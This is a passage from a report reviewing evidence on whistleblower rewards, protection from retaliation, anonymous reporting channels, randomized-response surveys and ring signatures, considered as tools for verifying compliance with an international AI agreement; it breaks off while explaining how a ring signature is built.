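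Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used the F-score rather than a count of frauds. This formula estimates the likelihood of accounting manipulation from a company's published figures, such as its accruals (roughly, income and costs recorded but not yet received or paid), performance and outside financing.

Berger and Lee also needed a comparison group, but Dodd–Frank applied to every listed American company at almost the same time. However, 17 states and the District of Columbia already had their own False Claims Acts covering financial fraud. If the pension fund of a state with such a law owned shares in a company, an employee who reported accounting fraud there could earn a reward from the state. Berger and Lee used these companies as the comparison group because their employees could earn rewards before the SEC programme began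 in 2011, so the new programme should have changed less for them.

The likelihood of fraud fell by 12–22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others, depending on the statistical model. In a summary of the study, Berger and Lee combine the middle of that range, 17%, with an estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time. That would mean the programme prevents fraud at about 1.9% of such companies. They also found that the state laws had reduced the likelihood of fraud by 11.5%, and by more where the rewards were more generous. An earlier estimate by Lee alone was 7% (Chicago Booth).

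The link to the size of state rewards is the most useful result here because Dodd–Frank introduced protection from retaliation along with the money, so the 12–22% could reflect both. The F-score is a weak point because a company that fears whistleblowers could stop cheating or could cheat in ways that leave its accounts looking normal, and the score would improve either way. Berger and Lee found no effect on audit fees but did not estimate the programme's other costs.

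Dey and colleagues cite several other papers that found whistleblowing deterred misleading accounts or aggressive tax avoidance, including a 2017 paper by Wiedman and Zhu.

Leder-Luis, in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, studied the bills that health-care providers send to Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. These bills show whether other providers stop claiming for a type of overbilling after a lawsuit exposes it. Leder-Luis estimates that $1.9 billion in whistleblower settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion through deterrence. Patients' health also improved modestly after a lawsuit over fraudulent spine surgery.

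The ten-to-one ratio comes from case studies of successful suits, so it may not hold for an average one. It also measures what happens after a whistleblower wins, not how many of those whistleblowers would have sued without a reward. Still, it is probably the strongest evidence that whistleblowing changes the behaviour of people who were never accused. That change was visible in Medicare's data because every provider has to submit its bills. The nearest equivalent in an AI agreement would be a record of what each declared chip had run, but hidden data centres would leave no such record.

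### Laboratory evidence

Experimenters avoid the problem of undetected fraud because they create the wrongdoing and so know about all of it. Dey and colleagues cite two experiments, one with internal auditors (Xu and Ziegenfuss, 2008) and one with business students (Pope and Lee, 2013), which found that people were more likely to report if they would be paid for it.

*Motivating Whistleblowers* describes an experiment on how money and social approval affect whistleblowing. Employees could report a manager's law-breaking, which benefited the firm but harmed the public. Financial rewards made them significantly more likely to report. In some versions, other participants could express approval or disapproval, which encouraged reporting when the public knew about the harm and discouraged it otherwise. Rewards did little to weaken the effect of this social judgement.

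Spagnolo and Nyreröd, in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, reviewed the experiments and field studies and called the evidence "rather encouraging". The experiments are good evidence of the direction of an effect, but they provide little evidence of how large a reward has to be, because no laboratory can threaten participants with the loss of a career or with prison.

### Conscience and money

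A long-standing worry about rewards is that they replace a good motive with a worse one, which economists call crowding out. Someone who would have reported out of conscience may hesitate if colleagues will assume it was for the money. In the decision rule, crowding out means that offering a reward lowers *m*, the moral and social value of reporting.

Small rewards are the most likely to discourage reports. Suppose a tip has a 10% chance of success and an engineer would find being thought mercenary as bad as losing $10,000. A $50,000 reward adds only $5,000 in expected money, so offering it makes a report less likely. A $5 million reward adds $500,000, which is far more than the loss.

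The evidence suggests that money only weakly crowds out moral motives at the sums American programmes pay. Dey and colleagues found more suits when rewards grew, whereas strong crowding out should have led to fewer. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, which Beri and Baker cite for the whistleblowers' moral motives, shows that moral and financial motives can coexist, at least in people's own accounts, though the study would not have included anyone put off by the money.

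No one has tested money rewards on AI researchers who believe that a violation endangers the world. Some of them might find a cash offer insulting. A programme could let whistleblowers refuse the reward or give it away, which would cost it nothing.

### False and worthless tips

Critics argue that rewards attract opportunists, and there is plenty of evidence that they attract worthless submissions. Two people have sent the SEC tens of thousands of tips between them. In fiscal 2025 the SEC barred five people from its whistleblower programme, which its rules allow for anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims. Fewer than 30% of the False Claims Act suits in Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's main sample ended in a settlement. In an earlier version of their paper (2019), they said that this raised the concern that the law triggers many meritless allegations.

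A whistleblower whose case fails may still have been right about the fraud but lacked the documents to prove it. Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards made the average case better, since the share of suits that settled rose along with the number of suits. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in an earlier draft of their study, also concluded that rewards helped detection "without increasing frivolous suits".

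Both results come from the False Claims Act, under which even a worthless claim is expensive to bring. The whistleblower needs a lawyer, must file a complaint in court, and may wait years for an answer. Sending the SEC a tip costs almost nothing. In *Noise Reduction*, Casey and Niblett model court-run and agency-run schemes and argue that court-run schemes can be better at separating good information from bad. An AI programme would have to work like the SEC's, because an engineer in hiding can't be expected to file a lawsuit, so it should plan for a large number of worthless tips.

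Most of those junk tips take up staff time but do little harm to deterrence, since investigators are unlikely to believe the SEC's two prolific correspondents or a typical crank. Forged tips from a rival state are a harder problem, and fraud enforcement has produced no data on them.

### Delay

Whistleblowers may be tempted to wait, because the reward grows with the damage. Both American programmes try to counter this. The False Claims Act rewards the first person to file, and the SEC cuts the percentage for unreasonable delay. In fiscal 2025, 48 people received SEC awards, and the SEC reduced eight awards because of delay.

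Those eight cases don't show that the money caused the delay. People also put off reporting because they are afraid, or because they hope the company will fix the problem. No study described here measures how much rewards change how long people wait. Even a short delay could matter for an AI agreement, since a training run might be over in months, while a False Claims Act case typically spends about two years under seal before litigation starts. A reward that shrinks with each month the whistleblower waits would be a sensible precaution.

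### Internal channels

Companies complain that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government, leaving managers no chance to fix the problem first. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, proposed limiting the award to 10% for anyone who sued without first using the employer's reporting system. It also proposed a $15 million cap on all awards, which by its calculation would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases of the previous 25 years. That calculation assumes that the same people would have come forward for $15 million.

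The share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally did not fall when rewards grew after the three court rulings. It was about half in the 2019 version of the study. Whistleblowers were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Many whistleblowers who bypassed internal channels therefore seem to have judged their employers correctly.

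According to lawsuits by whistleblowers who had reported internally, most companies ignored the problem, 10% tried to cover it up and only 6% opened an investigation. These figures reflect only the whistleblowers' accounts and leave out cases in which the company fixed the problem and nobody sued. The SEC doesn't require employees to report internally, but it may raise their award if they do.

The objection is much weaker for violations of an AI agreement. A lab's management might well want to hear about an engineer's mistake in a declaration. But if management or the government ordered the violation, they would mainly learn from an internal report which employee to watch.

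### Britain's change of course

In 2014, Britain's financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, studied the American reward programmes and decided against rewards. They told Parliament that they had seen no empirical evidence that payments increased the number or quality of reports, and they thought a scheme would need a complex and costly structure. They also worried about malicious reports, entrapment and damage to companies' internal reporting systems, and pointed out that rewards help only the few whistleblowers whose information leads to a fine.

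The last point still holds, since the SEC's awards went to 48 people in a year when it received about 27,000 tips. The claim about evidence holds up poorly today. Dyck and colleagues had already published their comparison by then, although it covered fraud against the government more than finance. The studies by Dey and colleagues and by Berger and Lee came later.

Other British authorities have since moved towards paying whistleblowers. The Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. In 2024 Nick Ephgrave, then head of the Serious Fraud Office, called for payments to whistleblowers in fraud cases. In November 2025 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, launched a scheme modelled on American ones. The scheme, which is too new to have a track record, offers 15–30% of the extra tax collected when a tip brings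 in at least £1.5 million.

### What the American results depend on

Both American programmes pay whistleblowers a share of the fine. The violator therefore supplies the money, the reward grows with the offence, and the government never has to put a separate value on each tip. But whistleblowers get nothing when the government can't collect the fine, as happened to the SEC's unpaid whistleblower. A verification body can't force a state to pay, so it would need its own money and a published scale of rewards that did not depend on what it collected.

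The False Claims Act also depends on courts that are independent of the government. If the Department of Justice declines a case, the whistleblower can still take it to a judge. The 1994 ruling went against the department's interest in controlling settlements. Secrecy limits even this system, since a small number of the suits that remain sealed may involve national security, an area in which state-backed labs are likely to work. The SEC programme relies on courts too. A company can challenge the SEC's case in court, which gives the agency a reason to check its whistleblowers' claims.

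Finally, the whistleblower has to believe that the payer will keep its word, possibly for a long time. Of the three large rewards in the study by Dyck and colleagues, one took about five years to arrive and another about ten. By then, the people who promised a reward will often have left office. The law sets a minimum award of 10%, but the SEC still decides whether a tip led to the enforcement action, and it has been refusing a larger share of claims. Chicago Booth quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that the programme "often ignores its own rules". Troutman warns that the decline in awards could discourage people from coming forward.

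An engineer deciding whether to report a state-backed lab would have more reason to doubt that the reward would be paid, since the verification body's budget might depend on the government the engineer is accusing. States could reduce that doubt by paying the reward money, before the agreement takes effect, into a fund run by trustees whom no single member can overrule.

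## Protection from retaliation and its measured effects

Rewards take years to arrive, if they arrive at all, while an employer can retaliate within days. Governments can protect whistleblowers in three ways. They can ban retaliation, so that employers avoid it for fear of the penalty. They can compensate people who have suffered it, through back pay, damages or the return of their old job. They can also stop it before it happens, for example by hiding the whistleblower's name, moving them out of the employer's reach, or getting a court order that blocks a dismissal.

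In the decision rule, bans and prevention lower *q*, the chance of retaliation, and compensation lowers *L*, the resulting loss. Most whistleblower laws combine a ban with compensation. How well both work depends on whether victims can prove their claims.

### How a retaliation claim works

Section 11(c) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act) of 1970 bans employers from punishing workers who complain about unsafe conditions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, investigates retaliation claims. The Department of Labor's *Why Whistleblowers Matter* defines retaliation as any adverse action that could discourage a reasonable employee from speaking out.

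A worker who is fired for reporting a safety hazard to OSHA has 30 days to file a retaliation claim, whereas most American whistleblower statutes allow at least 180, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. Around 600 claims failed between 2011 and 2014 because they missed the deadline, some by only a day. Workers can file in any language, orally or in writing, but must give their full name and address, according to LexisNexis' *Whistleblower Complaint Response and Defense Strategies Under Section 11(c)*.

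Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* describes how OSHA handles a retaliation claim. An investigator checks that the claim meets the legal requirements, asks the employer for its version and lets the worker reply. The investigator may also interview witnesses, and OSHA sometimes tries to mediate. If the investigator finds no reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, OSHA dismisses the claim, and the worker can ask its whistleblower directorate for a review. If the investigator finds reasonable cause, the Labor Department's lawyers, not the worker, decide whether to sue.

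The hard part of a retaliation claim is proving the employer's motive. According to the National Law Review, the crucial question is whether the employer acted because the worker had exercised a protected right. The employer can say that it was cutting staff anyway, and it holds most of the records that would show otherwise.

Other laws make retaliation easier to prove. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends a two-step test. The whistleblower first shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. The paper also recommends treating any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise, as a Californian law does. Bigus and Momsen note that the European Union's whistleblower directive contains a similar presumption.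 The directive also shields people who follow its rules from civil and criminal liability.

In the early 2010s an average OSH Act retaliation investigation took 203 days, according to ISHN's *OSHA’s newest compliance officers*. OSHA's whistleblower staff shrank from 145 people in 2023 to 114 in 2025. They took on 3,352 new cases in 2025, about 29 per employee, up from 22. Claims that reach a judge can take far longer. In October 2024 OSHA announced that a federal judge had ordered the railway company CSX to reinstate two workers who had raised safety concerns in 2017 and to pay them $453,000.

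### How often claims succeed

The table totals six years of OSHA decisions under the OSH Act and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies.

| Outcome, fiscal years 2018–2023 | OSH Act (12,957 decisions) | Sarbanes–Oxley (803) | All statutes OSHA enforces (19,003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the claim | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| The parties settled | 26.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
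| OSHA dismissed the claim | 53.8% | 58.0% | 56.9% |
| The worker withdrew it | 18.9% | 10.3% | 16.3% |
| The worker took it to court instead | 0% | 11.1% | 1.7% |

The dismissal rate has changed little in years. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) puts it at 56% for 2006 to 2016.

About a quarter of claims end in a settlement, which OSHA classes as a positive outcome for the worker, so counting only the claims that OSHA upheld would make the system look worse than it is. But the figures don't include the size of the settlements, and some were probably small. The figures also don't show how many of the dismissed claims were true, and some workers with a good case lose because they have no documents.

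These odds greatly reduce the value of compensation to someone deciding whether to report. If a quarter of claimants recover everything they lost and the rest recover nothing, a person facing a $400,000 loss should expect to bear $300,000 of it on average. The Dodd–Frank Act doubles back pay for whistleblowers, but at the same odds that would cover only half the loss on average. Whistleblowers with strong evidence can expect better odds.

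An additional problem for AI engineers is that existing whistleblower statutes don't explicitly cover equity, which makes up much of their pay. Earlier court decisions suggest that a whistleblower could probably still recover it. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44–57% of it in equity.

### Whether bans change what employers do

A ban on retaliation could work even if most claims fail, because employers who fear being sued may never retaliate. OSHA's claims data don't capture this deterrence, so workplace behavior after a ban takes effect is a better test.

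Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) ran that test on American states in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*. US employers can normally dismiss workers for any reason. State courts gradually made an exception for dismissals that violate public policy, and later rulings extended it to workers who claim compensation for an injury (from 1973) or blow the whistle (from 1981). Only California had the exception in 1970, but 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990, so Johnson and colleagues could compare states with and without it.

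Rates of workplace injury and illness fell by 11–13% after a state adopted the exception. The drop appeared within a year and lasted for several years. Employers also complied better with safety rules, which suggests that they had made their workplaces safer. If the exception made workers more willing to report injuries, the true improvement was larger than the measured one.

State legislatures passed their own bans in the same period, with much weaker results. Bans on firing people for claiming injury compensation had no detectable effect, and bans on firing whistleblowers had a small and uncertain one. Injuries fell further where the penalties were larger. A worker dismissed in violation of the courts' exception can sue for punitive damages, which can be very large, whereas section 11(c) does not even fine the employer. In 1990, fewer than 10% of OSHA's own inspectors said that workers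 could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

This is the best evidence that legal protection works, but it isn't only about whistleblowing. The exception also made it safer for workers to claim compensation for injuries. Those claims raise the employer's insurance premiums, which alone could explain part of the improvement. The effect was also considerably larger at employers with unions, which help workers file claims and which a secret AI project is unlikely to have.

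### Whether workers report more when they have less to lose

Increases in unemployment benefits can isolate the effect of *L*, because losing a job then costs less while the reward and the moral reasons for reporting stay the same. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in American benefits to test whether employees then sent the regulator more complaints about workplace safety.

Complaints increased, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the additional complaints had substance. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. According to a seminar abstract of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a law that eliminated job losses for whistleblowers would increase complaints by 36.9%.

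That number is an extrapolation from higher benefits to a perfect law, which no country has. Taken at face value, it is a useful but modest gain. If it also applied to the invented 1% chance that each insider reports, a project with 15 insiders would have about a 19% chance of producing a tip, up from 14%. The law would not affect people who stay silent for other reasons. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, point out that employees often don't know that a regulator's programme exists, or doubt that it will investigate.

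### False reports in the laboratory

Protection can also lead people to report violations that did not happen. Mechtenberg and colleagues tested this with 600 participants, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. In each round, an "employer" could break a rule for profit at the expense of a bystander. An "employee" could report the employer, truthfully or not, and a "prosecutor" could pay to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee unless the employee had protection. Some employees were unproductive, so the employer would profit from dismissing them whether or not they had reported.

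The table compares three versions of the game.

| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports | Protection only if an investigation confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees who reported real violations** | | | |
| Productive | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| **Employees who reported when there was no violation** | | | |
| Productive | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Unproductive | 23% | 81% | 19% |
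| **Reports that prosecutors investigated** | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| **Employers who broke the rule** | | | |
| With a productive employee | 42% | 56% | 46% |
| With an unproductive employee | 38% | 39% | 20% |

Protecting everyone who reported brought in more true reports, but it did not reduce rule-breaking. Most unproductive employees filed false reports to keep their jobs, so only 58% of reports were true, compared with 71% without protection, and prosecutors ignored more of them. Rule-breaking appeared to increase with productive employees, but the increase was not statistically significant. Granting protection once a report had triggered an investigation did not significantly reduce false reports.

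False reports almost disappeared among productive employees when protection required proof. That version also had the least rule-breaking by employers with unproductive employees, though its advantage over no protection could be due to chance. It relied on investigators who never made a mistake. In another version, where investigators missed 30% of real violations, employees reported nearly as often, but the share of employers who broke the rule with a productive employee rose from 46% to 65%. A verification body looking for hidden computers would also miss some violations, so it would probably face the same problem.

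Withholding protection until a report is proven also leaves whistleblowers exposed to retaliation in the meantime. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention a German geriatric nurse who lost her job after correctly reporting her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

The students risked a few euros and the only retaliation was dismissal, so the percentages will not carry over to an AI lab, but the incentive to lie might. An AI programme that offered a visa to anyone with a plausible story would tempt people who simply wanted to emigrate. The programme could instead provide temporary shelter on a plausible report and make permanent benefits depend on what investigators find, while still protecting people who were honestly mistaken.

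Other experiments give mixed results. Bigus and Momsen describe one in which protection may have made American accountants, but not German ones, more willing to report fraud. In another, graduate students with auditing experience were less willing to report when the hotline's policy vividly described possible retaliation and the protections against it, possibly because the policy reminded them of the risk.

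### What happens to people who report

For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello interviewed 26 whistleblowers whose cases against drug companies had ended in settlements. Of the 22 who had worked for the accused company, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally, and 18 said the company put pressure on them after they complained. At least eight described devastating financial losses. One sold two houses and lost his cars and retirement savings. Thirteen reported stress-related illnesses, and six reported divorces or other serious family conflict. Only two of the 22 still worked in the pharmaceutical industry. The four who had not worked for the accused company reported no similar problems.

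These whistleblowers' cases had succeeded, but they took 4.9 years on average and paid a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees. Most of the whistleblowers still considered the money small for what they had been through, though 22 of the 26 felt reporting had been important for ethical or other personal reasons.

Dey and colleagues found milder consequences for False Claims Act whistleblowers across many industries. According to the whistleblowers' lawsuits, companies fired more than a third of them, harassed about 16% and did not retaliate in 21% of cases. Dey and colleagues then traced the careers of 89 whistleblowers through a professional networking site. On average, they found a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to one that was as good or better. In their most recent job, typically eight years after the lawsuit, that share was 58%, and 42% worked in a different industry.

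Public records for a larger group of whistleblowers showed no increase in bankruptcies and no meaningful difference in divorces, compared with similar colleagues from the same companies. The same comparison produced the income loss of up to $6,500 a year. That figure may be too low because Dey and colleagues inferred income from the median in each person's neighbourhood, so a whistleblower who lost a salary but stayed in the same house would not show up as poorer. The 89 careers may also be unusually good, since people whose careers have collapsed have less reason to keep an online profile.

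The drug-company whistleblowers worked in an industry with a few large employers, where a bad reputation spreads easily. Frontier AI is also a small industry, so its whistleblowers could find it equally hard to stay in the field.

Estimates of how often employers retaliate vary even more. Research by Near and Miceli, cited by Mechtenberg and colleagues, found rates from 6% to 38%, well below the rate in Beri and Baker's 30 famous cases. Among 17 employee whistleblowers studied by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 82% were fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed. Famous cases probably overstate the risk. Samples drawn from lawsuits probably do too, because people whose employers treat them well have less reason to sue.

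### Harm that money cannot undo

All of this evidence comes from workplaces where the worst likely outcome is a lost career. Compensation suits this harm because a court can estimate lost wages and make the employer pay them. A verification body with its own fund could compensate an AI engineer for lost shares, a period without work or the cost of moving abroad, without anyone having to win a case in the violator's courts.

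Money could not give someone back ten years spent in prison, and a prisoner might have no way to receive it. Few people would accept such a sentence for any sum, so a promise of payment afterwards would hardly affect their decision whether to report. Exiles can spend the money, but it does not let them go home or see their parents.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. A factory worker who is dismissed after complaining has to show that the complaint was the reason. An engineer whose government brings a tax charge two years after a tip would have to show that the tip prompted the charge, and that government would hold the evidence. The verification body might not be able to prove the link either.

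Relatives are the hardest to protect. Ganz and Koch would extend the ban on retaliation to close relatives when harming them would deter a reasonable person from reporting. This could help a whistleblower's husband if a company fires him, because he can go to court, but it would do little if the police detain him. Relatives at risk of arrest need to be out of the government's reach before it learns who sent the tip.

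## Anonymity and secure ways to report

An employer can retaliate only against people it suspects, so hiding who sent a tip lowers *q*, the chance of retaliation. This protection doesn't depend on winning a court case, so it works even against a government that controls the courts. But an anonymous sender is harder to question or pay.

### Hotlines, lawyers and drop boxes

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to let employees report accounting problems anonymously. Companies do this through hotlines, which take reports by phone, web form or email and pass them to a suitable department, such as the company's lawyers or internal auditors. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018) found that more than 90% of companies pay an outside firm to run the hotline.

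The SEC rewards anonymous tips only if the whistleblower has a lawyer. The lawyer checks who the client is, submits the tip without the client's name and passes on investigators' follow-up questions. A lawyer working for a share of the reward also has a reason to turn away hopeless cases. The whistleblower has to reveal their name to the SEC before it pays. This arrangement protects whistleblowers much less in countries where the police can search the lawyer's office.

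Many news organisations run encrypted online drop boxes. The best known, SecureDrop, gives each source a random codename, which the source can use to return and read the journalists' replies. This lets them converse without the journalists learning who the source is. The connection runs through Tor, a network that hides where a message came from. Baker and colleagues point out that tools like Tor do not protect people who work in view of a camera or use a computer that has been tampered with. Staff on a secret state project might well face both risks.

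### Whether people use them and anyone follows up

Only four of the 30 famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, but anonymity is common in everyday reporting. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations that use the company's software. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. The median was 71% for web reports and 50% for phone calls.

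Most such reports have little in common with a tip about a secret training run. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines nearly two million earlier reports from NAVEX's systems, covering more than 1,000 listed American companies. About 55% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and only 0.7% concerned accounting. Companies that received more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. This may be because managers fixed problems early, or because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

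To test whether hotlines work, Soltes sent nearly 250 companies four inquiries about invented misconduct: manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a link to the wrong website. In *Paper Versus Practice*, the published version of the study, Soltes (2020) reports that about 10% of companies failed to respond in time. In the earlier version, 13% of companies explicitly discouraged anonymity. Companies with recent regulatory violations or signs of weak internal controls were more likely to do so.

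A prompt reply does not guarantee an investigation. Soltes quotes a manager at the security company ADT, who wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year but that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years had described a single theft scheme that cost the company more than $100,000. The manager estimated that a proper response to the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

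Anonymous tips seem to get less attention than named ones. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced members of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's accounts, judged the credibility of an allegation against senior executives and decided how much to spend investigating it. The researchers concluded that committee members can fail to investigate anonymous allegations sufficiently. According to strategy+business, they allocated about $24,000 to investigate an anonymous allegation and $40,000 for a named one. They may spend less because anonymous complaints can lack detail and nobody can question the sender, but they may also fear for their own positions if an investigation goes badly for the company.

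At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, investigators found 34% of anonymous reports at least partly correct, compared with 50% of named ones. The anonymous share is lower but still far too large to ignore. Anonymous senders may be wrong more often, or investigators may have less to work with. Only 31% of anonymous senders returned to the system after filing, so investigators usually had no chance to ask them anything. NAVEX leaves out reports that investigators closed for lack of information, which are probably more often anonymous, so the true gap could be wider.

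Soltes suggests that the FBI test company hotlines by calling them. Member states could similarly test a verification body's office by sending it invented tips and seeing how it responds.

### When only a few people know

A report can identify its sender even without a name. If *k* people knew the reported fact and the employer has no other clues, the employer can suspect each of them with probability 1/*k*. That is 0.5% if 200 people knew and 20% if five did.

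Those percentages understate the practical difference, because an employer can interrogate or dismiss five people, but dismissing 200 would probably end the project. For someone in the group of five, *q* could be close to 1 no matter who sent the tip, and a conscientious engineer may stay silent to protect the other four.

Details in a tip further shrink the group of people who could have sent it. Suppose 200 people know that a training run took place, 40 know which building it used and 30 know when it started. Perhaps only five know all three facts. Inspectors need those details, so including them raises both *p*, the chance that the tip succeeds, and *q*. An employer can also shrink the group deliberately by telling each employee a slightly different version of a fact and seeing which version leaks.

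### Adding random reports

An inspection that follows a tip can also expose the sender. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel model a wrongdoer who threatens to punish a potential whistleblower if the authorities intervene. This threat works better the more closely the authorities' actions follow the whistleblower's messages, so authorities who respond too strongly receive no reports.

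They propose making the response noisier by sometimes intervening when nobody has complained. Suppose a verification body oversees 100 sites and receives tips about five of them. It inspects those five and a random fifth of the other 95, which adds 19. An inspected site then has only a 5 in 24 chance, about 21%, of having been reported.

The same method can protect written records. For example, the verification body might ask 200 employees whether they know of an undeclared training run. A computer records every "yes" correctly but changes a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". If four people say yes, the computer will change about 39 of the other 196 answers, so the record will show about 43 "yes" answers. If someone steals the record, each "yes" in it has only about a 9% chance of being real.

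In general, if a share *r* of people say yes and the computer changes a share *π* of the "no" answers, the chance that a recorded "yes" is real is

*r* / (*r* + *π*(1 − *r*))

The verification body can still estimate how many people really said yes by subtracting *π* from the recorded share and dividing by 1 − *π*. Here the recorded share is 21.6%, so the estimate is (0.216 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 2%, or four people out of 200.

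Small groups get much less protection. If one person in a group of five says yes, a recorded "yes" has a 56% chance of being real at the same 20% rate. Lowering that chance to 24% would require changing 80% of the "no" answers to "yes", which would leave almost no information in the record.

The computer has to add the noise because people will not reliably do it themselves. In a method from 1965, survey respondents secretly roll a die and answer "yes" regardless of the truth if certain numbers come up. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) notes that respondents often ignore the die and give the safer answer, "no". If everyone does that, a "yes" becomes incriminating again.

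### A test in Bangladeshi garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tried random reports at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a university research institute phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The analysis covers 2,143 of these workers and excludes the rest, mainly because one interviewer had not followed the procedure for recording answers.

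The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. Some answered directly. For others, the system recorded about one in five "no" answers as "yes", and the interviewer explained this before asking the questions.

| Type of harassment | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase with random reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points (290%) |
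| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points (271%) |

The increases are estimates of how many more workers really said yes, after removing the random answers. For physical harassment, they imply that about three-quarters of the people willing to report under the noisy system would have kept quiet if asked directly. Two other changes, friendlier conversation before the questions and not asking for the worker's team or supervisor, had no clear effect.

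Workers might have misunderstood the system, since they averaged fewer than seven years of schooling. About 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted all of these workers' answers as "no", the increases shrank but remained statistically significant. The explanation of the system might also have caused the increases just by making the survey sound safer. To check, the researchers asked everyone another sensitive question, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave, without adding noise. Workers in both groups answered it similarly, which suggests that the random reports themselves made the difference, though Boudreau and colleagues accept that this evidence isn't conclusive.

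They also could not check whether the complaints were true. They assumed that the stigma of reporting harassment would keep workers from inventing it. This assumption would be much less safe for an AI agreement, where a rival state could gain from a false report. The factory's management had also invited the survey, which the managers of a secret project would not do. Still, this is the best field evidence that people stay silent because a report could identify them, and that changing how an office records answers can help.

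### What the noise costs investigators

In the example with 200 employees, four real reports produced about 43 recorded ones. If nobody had reported anything, the computer would have produced 40 on average. Chance would put the count between 34 and 46 about three-quarters of the time, so the verification body could not tell from a count of 43 whether anyone had made a real report.

Fixing the number of random reports in advance largely solves this. For example, the computer could pick exactly 40 of the 200 people beforehand and record "yes" for them whatever they say. A total of 41 then shows that at least one person really said yes. A single whistleblower has an 80% chance of raising the total, failing only if the computer picked that person. Boudreau and colleagues used a version of this design, but they warn that it protects people less if the data leak. An employer who saw the recorded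 answers would know that somebody had talked, though it would have 41 suspects. If it also had the computer's list, it could identify the whistleblower.

The verification body also cannot ask follow-up questions without undoing the protection. When workers in Bangladesh reported harassment directly, the researchers asked whether they had already complained to the company. They could not ask this in the noisy version because the answers would have separated real reports from random ones. A recorded "yes" about a training run would likewise not identify the building or the date.

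Waiting for several complaints about the same team would not have helped much in Bangladesh. Among teams where at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment, the researchers estimated that only 8% had a second worker who did. For threats, the figure was 17%.

Boudreau and colleagues conclude that noisy reports justify only mild action, such as sending a supervisor on a training course. For an AI agreement, the equivalent might be another round of interviews or an extra routine inspection, but not an accusation against a state.

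### Proving that an insider wrote the tip

Anyone can claim to work at a lab, but a ring signature lets someone prove they belong to a group without revealing which member they are. The cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Tauman described and named the method in 2001.

An ordinary digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, and anyone with the public key can check that the signer wrote the message. To make a ring signature, the signer picks a list of people with public keys, such as all 200 engineers at a lab. The others do not have to agree or even know. The signature proves only that one of the 200 signed the message.

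Each public key defines a calculation that anyone can do forwards but only the holder of the private key can do backwards. In simplified form, a ring signature is a set of 200 numbers, one for each engineer, that satisfies

*f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₂₀₀(*x*₂₀₀) = *T*

where *f*₁ is the first engineer's calculation, *x*₁ is the number next to that engineer's name, and *T* depends on the message. The signer proceeds as follows:

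1. Choose random numbers for the other 199 engineers and run their calculations forwards.
2. Work out what the one remaining term must be for the total to equal *T*.
3. Use the private key to run that last calculation backwards, which gives the missing number.

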